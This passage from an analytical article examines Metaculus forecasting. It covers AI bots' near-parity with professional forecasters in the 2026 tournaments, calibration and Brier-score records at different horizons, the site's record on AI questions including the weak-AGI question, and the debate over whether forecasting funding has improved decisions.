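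Better models probably explain part of it. The ten highest-placed outside bot makers who answered Metaculus's spring survey had all used recent versions of OpenAI's GPT-5. The software around the models seems to have improved too. At least one of Metaculus's own bots, which use a simple prompt, had finished in the top ten of every earlier tournament, but in spring 2026 the best of them came 18th.

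### What the summer result means

Wilson (2026) reports a p-value of 0.935 for the summer gap in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large 93.5% of the time, so the summer tournament provides no real evidence that the Pros were better. It also doesn't prove that the teams were equal, because the confidence interval includes a lead of about six points for either side. A lead of that size would be much smaller than the Pros' lead in 2025, but it could still matter to someone relying on the forecasts.

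The change from spring to summer is also too small to count as progress (p = 0.784). An earlier improvement did not last. After the score rose from −11.3 to −8.9 in late 2024, Metaculus published an analysis titled *Q4 AI Benchmarking: Bots Are Closing The Gap*, but the bots did worse in each of the next two tournaments.

Differences can also average out to near zero. In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the other types, although there were too few of each type to be confident about this. In summer, when Wilson ranked everyone individually, Pros took six of the top ten places, including the top four, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Pooling only the best bots also helped the bots' result, as a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

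The questions were short-term, and those in the spring tournament resolved by May, so they can't show whether bots would be good at estimating the chance of a nuclear war or an AI disaster over several decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported similar results on another test in July 2026. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *Not So Fast* that a ForecastBench question such as whether July would be the warmest on record can be answered from climate data, unlike its clients' questions about unfamiliar crises. Some of Metaculus's questions had the same limitation, including one on March temperatures, but others were about politics and law.

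### Bots in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup has about 50 questions each season and is mainly for people, but bots can enter too. In spring 2026, a bot from the company Preseen came third, behind two people. On August 20, with the summer Cup still running, a bot called laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten spots, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). In July, Metaculus users had put the chance of a bot winning that Cup at only 15%.

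These results fit with the near-parity in FutureEval but are weaker evidence. Coming first among more than a thousand entrants takes luck as well as skill, and the Cup ranks individuals instead of averaging ten of them. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, compared the results to exhibition matches. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander found that only two people and two bots from the spring Cup's top ten were in the top ten again partway through the summer. One of Preseen's bots had dropped to about 40th.

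Simple bots did less well. Metaculus's own entry in the spring Cup ranked 33rd in a large field. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that it also ranked 33rd among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which put it below the middle of that group.

### What cheap AI forecasts mean for the site

Human forecasts are slow to collect. Labenz noted in 2024 that fewer than 1,500 people had forecast on Metaculus's widely cited questions about when general AI will arrive, even after years of attention. Alexander asked an AI forecaster from the company FutureSearch whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, in five minutes and for $8. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a top human forecaster gave 5 to 10%. Nobody will know which forecast was best until 2040. Alexander estimated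 that hiring a team of top human forecasters would cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks.

This could help with the problem Turan described. A decision maker usually wants to compare many options and ask what would change the answer. De Neufville thinks this is often too slow and expensive to do with people, and he expects AI to make it practical. He also says the best human forecasters already use AI for research, so some of what Metaculus collects from people probably depends on AI already.

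Metaculus has proposed using AI to support its forecasters. Chevalier suggested that language models could make reasonable first estimates on questions that attract few people and pick out the main arguments in long comment threads. Forecasters would then correct the models' output, which he thought would be easier than writing everything from scratch. He also wanted forecasters and decision makers to write questions together, because even accurate forecasts are not useful if they answer the wrong question.

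Metaculus also still measures the bots against people and runs contests for human forecasters. In the Cup that began in August 2026, Metaculus (2026) set its Community Prediction against Llaneras and promised to add $2,500 to the $5,000 prize pool if the Community Prediction won. Many hobbyists now build bots, and they made seven of the ten best in the spring tournament.

People may have more to add on the unusual, long-term risks that Dempsey chose to focus on. Alexander asked the same two AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, with technical checks on data centers, and they answered 1% and 2.2%. He didn't give up on the idea. He wrote on Astral Codex Ten that forecasters have been tested much less on such events than on elections, and that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than top forecasters. He admitted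 that it looked bad to reject the AI forecasters' advice the first time it challenged his views.

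## Judging the results: how accurate and how useful the forecasts have been

Researchers have checked the accuracy of Metaculus many times, but evidence that someone made a better decision because of it is much harder to find. A forecast can be accurate without affecting any decision. Suppose Metaculus gives a flood a 70% chance and the flood comes, but the town had already decided to build a wall. The wall would have protected the town even without the forecast.

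### Scores over time

Some years ago, in his post *Metaculus*, Laughlin gave the Brier score for the site's yes-or-no questions as 0.117, less than half the 0.25 that always answering 50% would score. Later figures vary with the time of the forecast being scored. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* puts the Community Prediction at 0.126, but a commenter who looked up roughly the same period on Metaculus's track record page found 0.092. The lower figure uses the forecast at the time each question resolved, when the answer is often nearly obvious. The higher one probably includes earlier forecasts too.

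Metaculus's records from about the same time show how the Community Prediction did further ahead:

| Time before resolution | All questions | Brier score | AI questions | Brier score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,710 | 0.092 | 46 | 0.198 |
| 1 month | 1,463 | 0.112 | 40 | 0.205 |
| 6 months | 777 | 0.127 | 21 | 0.240 |
| 1 year | 334 | 0.145 | 13 | 0.254 |
| 3 years | 57 | 0.133 | 1 | 0.292 |
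| 5 years | 8 | 0.278 | 0 | – |

Forecasts became less accurate as the horizon lengthened to a year. The better score at three years comes from only 57 questions. Long-running questions also resolved No somewhat more often, and a crowd can score well on those by giving everything a low probability. At five years the crowd scored worse than a constant forecast of 50% would have, but eight questions are too few to prove much. Metaculus has almost no track record on the long-term risks that Dempsey chose to focus on.

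More recently, Metaculus has argued for its accuracy by comparing its forecasts with those of others. According to Metaculus's *Less Noise, More Truth*, the Community Prediction ranked in the 99.5th percentile of the Astral Codex Ten forecasting contest in 2023 and in the 97.7th in 2024. That is impressive but not surprising, since combining many estimates cancels out some of their errors. It is more interesting that Metaculus beat both real-money markets and the election site FiveThirtyEight on the 2022 midterms. But that was one election, and forecasts for races on the same night tend to be wrong in the same direction.

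### Calibration at longer range

In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Dillon examined the Community Prediction on 798 resolved yes-or-no questions. Forecasts made less than a year ahead were very well calibrated. For longer-range forecasts, events happened less often than predicted, and the gap grew the further ahead the forecasts were made. The sample of high-probability long-range forecasts was tiny, as only two questions reached about 90% with more than two years to go, and neither stayed there long.

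The crowd was also too cautious. If events had happened as often as its short-range forecasts implied, those forecasts would have earned a Brier score of 0.172 (lower is better), but they earned 0.151. Most forecasts were below 50%, and the events happened even less often than forecast, so bolder forecasts would have scored better.

Dillon found the same long-range problem on PredictionBook, an older and less formal site with far more long-term forecasts. The correction that best fitted its data would lower a 50% forecast made one to three years ahead to about 35%, though Dillon didn't recommend applying this as a formula. The forecasts may be too high because people judge how plausible a story sounds and forget how rarely such things happen.

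All such studies can be skewed by questions that resolve early. Suppose 100 events each have a 20% chance of happening by 2035. By 2026 perhaps ten have happened, and those questions have resolved Yes. The others stay open, because those events could still happen. A study of the resolved questions in 2026 would therefore find that events given a 20% chance happened every time.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect on Metaculus, using 435,259 forecasts by 12,795 people on 2,018 events. When the researchers collected the data in August 2024, only 35 of the events had happened before a deadline that had not yet passed. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events, for any given forecast, by 1.47 percentage points. Because this error makes events look more common, and Dillon found them less common than forecast, removing it from Dillon's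 data would probably make the long-range overestimates look larger.

### A million forecasts on four platforms

In October 2026 a team led by Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University published a much larger study in PNAS. It covers 1,014,122 contracts and questions from Metaculus and the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. People trade with real money on Polymarket and Kalshi, and with play money on Manifold. Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, summarized the main result as events given a p% chance happening about p% of the time.

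The exceptions are in important subjects. *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language news article from NEWSru.co.il, reports that the platforms' probabilities were too high for events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for events connected with elections. So if the platforms give a 20% chance of war, the true chance is probably somewhat lower.

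These results are probably weak evidence about Metaculus. It had about 2,000 resolved yes-or-no questions in August 2024, equal to 0.2% of the study's total, and its share is probably still below 1% even with everything it has resolved since. The researchers found good calibration across the platforms, but the biases by subject come mostly from the markets, and Metaculus users could have different ones.

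Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, was less impressed than Tabarrok, because a market that gave every team a 50% chance in a sport without draws would be perfectly calibrated and useless. Decker prefers the Brier score, which combines three quantities:

Brier score = calibration error − separation + uncertainty

Separation measures how well the forecaster distinguishes likely events from unlikely ones, and uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen overall. If half the teams win, uncertainty is 0.25. The market that always gives every team a 50% chance has no calibration error and no separation, so it scores 0.25. If another market gives half the teams an 80% chance and the rest 20%, and each group wins exactly that often, its separation is 0.3², or 0.09, and its score is 0.25 − 0.09, or 0.16.

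This fits the study's other finding that the forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract's life, when traders still lacked much of the information. The forecasts improved after that mainly because traders got better at telling which events would happen. An earlier version of the paper, *The knowability of the future*, concluded that the future may be knowable "earlier and more broadly than often assumed." But early forecasts can be well calibrated and still uncertain, and a planner usually needs more certainty to make a decision.

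### The record on AI

AI has been a weak subject for the crowd. *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions* reported a Brier score of 0.237 on AI questions, hardly better than answering 50% every time. Metaculus staff members Peter Mühlbacher, Peter Scoblic and Will Aldred objected that this figure came from a small subset of the AI questions. In their analysis of all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, the Community Prediction scored 0.207 and the since-retired Metaculus Prediction scored 0.182.

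The three argued that a score of 0.207 isn't close to chance. When they simulated outcomes assuming the crowd's probabilities were exactly right, the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 in almost a quarter of the runs. The result is therefore consistent with perfect calibration, but also with some fairly bad calibration, because 64 questions are too few to distinguish the two. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would also score about 0.207 by giving every event a 29% chance, so the crowd knew something about AI, but not a lot.

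The Community Prediction did better on questions about amounts and dates, where forecasters spread probability over a range. Metaculus scored these with the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores of a long series of yes-or-no questions covering the range, such as "Will it happen by March?" and "Will it happen by April?" On 88 such range questions, the Community Prediction scored 0.096, compared with 0.172 for someone who considered every value equally likely. Many of the questions were about funding, laws or the popularity of research fields, so a good average doesn't show that the crowd can predict what AI will be able to do.

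Forecasters did badly on one small question about AI abilities. In Metaculus' *When will AI pass Chollet's ARC* (2024), they estimated when an AI would score at least 85% on a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Their median was July 8, 2026, and they gave only a 25% chance of it happening before late June 2025. Metaculus resolved the question with a date of December 20, 2024, five months after it opened. Only four people took part, so the result is weak evidence of how accurate the crowd is.

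### When will general AI arrive?

Metaculus describes its question on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as one of its most cited. There are in fact two well-known versions. The easier asks when the public will know of a "weakly general" AI, and requires one unified system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, at the level of a prize called the Loebner Silver;
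- do well on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether it can work out what a pronoun refers to;
- score as well as the top quarter of students on the SAT's mathematics section, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms.

The harder version's writer thought the earlier definition was out of date. That version includes a long Turing test, for example, so that a system can't succeed by passing as human for only a few minutes.

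The median forecast for the easier question was once October 18, 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a Manifold market that used it as a starting point. At least one trader bet against that date because of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and the requirement for a unified system. This was good reasoning. In February 2026, months after that date, Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, thought AI had met three of the conditions and only the Atari game remained.

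Even that count was generous, because Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronouns and GPT-4 with the SAT, while the question requires a single system. The limit on SAT exams is also hard to check for a model trained on a large part of the internet. Few people may have thought it worth training a leading model on the game. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) sets a limit of 30 minutes for learning it, and at one point the estimate from its 62 forecasters was April 29, 2026.

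The question therefore resolves when someone satisfies an old checklist, which could be years after AI has become more capable than the checklist's writer imagined. Forecasters who read the terms closely will allow for this, but others may answer according to what they assume the question means. Most people who see the median in a news article won't know which kind of forecaster produced it.

Such a forecast is also hard to prove wrong. Metaculus can't score it until the event happens or the question closes. If the median date passes without the event, that proves little, because forecasters always put half of the probability after that date. They can then move the median later, as they must have done here. Metaculus will eventually score the whole series of forecasts, but by then people will have relied on them for years.

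### Forecasts delivered and decisions changed

Several institutions have requested Metaculus forecasts and used them in some way. The strongest example is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which included the Pro Forecasters' probabilities in its outlook for the 2024–25 respiratory disease season. The agency must have thought the forecasts had some value, but we can't tell whether they changed a decision without knowing what it would have told hospitals otherwise.

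Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, used Metaculus's forecasts for comparison. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) links to Metaculus's probabilities alongside those of scholars and three AI forecasting companies. This use produced knowledge about forecasting rather than a policy. The comparison needs care because one company's system made its forecasts on June 16, while the scholars had until July 27.

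The evidence is weaker for the tournament on data from Our World in Data. Metaculus wrote in *Forecasting Our World in Data* that the two organizations had chosen the measures together and that the forecasts would give the statistics site insights it couldn't get before. But this was a promise made at the start, and a later account of how the forecasts changed an article or a research plan would be much stronger evidence.

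The same gap exists across the field. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* describes a report by a researcher named Scherer, who found strong evidence that human forecasting is a valuable tool. But Scherer thought the most important question was how much a policy's results benefit from better forecasts, and compared an ignored forecaster to Cassandra, the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. An organization could begin to answer that question with little effort by writing down its plan before it sees a forecast and again afterward. A change in the plan would show that the forecast had an effect, though not that the new plan was better.

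Forecasts may be most promising as warnings, which people can act on without having to trust the exact figure. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* identifies risk monitoring as the one area where the questions bettors trade on seem to match what readers want to know, such as whether Pakistan will strike India by Friday. Metaculus's work on red lines in Ukraine had the same purpose.

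### Was it worth the money?

In 2026 Marcus, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold for about a year, published an essay urging effective altruists to stop funding forecasting. Marcus estimated that they had spent close to $100 million on it. Metaculus's known awards from Open Philanthropy would be about an eighth of that. Other charitable spending has results that one can count, such as hens out of cages and lives saved from malaria, but Marcus saw nothing similar from forecasting. Marcus thought its supporters had started with a tool they enjoyed and then looked for problems to solve with it.

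Some of the essay's details don't fit Metaculus well. Marcus wrote that Metaculus continues to receive millions of dollars a year, but its last listed award was in May 2024. Marcus also argued that if forecasts were useful, funders would pay forecasting teams instead of platforms. Metaculus does have a paid team, and the CDC used its work. The essay's central complaint still applies, because a platform with more than a decade of forecasts should be able to name some decisions those forecasts improved.

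The fullest reply came from the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, who was defending his institute, not Metaculus. He wrote that its most important work was confidential and included informing AI companies' safety policies and advising senior American national security officials. This is plausible, since governments rarely publish the advice they take. The institute has shown its funders details that it can't publish, but everyone else, including other donors, has to trust people whose jobs are at stake.

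He added that much of the benefit is spread too widely to trace. Major reports on AI cite the institute's forecasts, and people choose careers partly based on when they expect powerful AI to arrive. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and public data projects, which nobody judges by counting lives saved. Marcus's standard does seem too strict for this kind of research. But a commenter pointed out that the reply assumed the influence was good, when it could also be bad. If a mistaken date for AGI sends hundreds of people into the wrong jobs, for example, the forecast has had a large but harmful effect.

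This is awkward for Metaculus because its best-known forecast is also one of its least tested. In the reply, the chief executive also criticized sites like Metaculus, writing that typical forecasting platforms don't attract the experts policy makers rely on and that officials can't easily cite their results in government reports. The CDC's outlook is an exception to the second point.

Metaculus doesn't seem to have answered Marcus directly. Its general defense, in *Less Noise, More Truth*, is that it provides a free public resource, with open scoring and visible reasoning, in place of pundits who are rarely held to account. It compares its forecasters to Wikipedia's editors. The comparison has some force, since few people would call Wikipedia useless even though hardly anyone could name a decision it changed. But Wikipedia's enormous readership is evidence that people find it useful, and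 *Less Noise, More Truth* gives neither readership figures nor an example of a decision that a forecast improved.

Someone who works on another forecasting project suggested a rough way to estimate what forecasts are worth: take an organization's budget, estimate the share of it that forecasts inform, and then estimate how much more effective they make that spending. Suppose forecasts inform 1% of a $1 billion budget and make that part 5% more effective. They would be worth $500,000 a year, enough to pay for a small team but not for a platform that costs millions. Ten such clients would bring the total to $5 million a year, which could justify such a platform. Only the organizations that use the forecasts could supply the real percentages.
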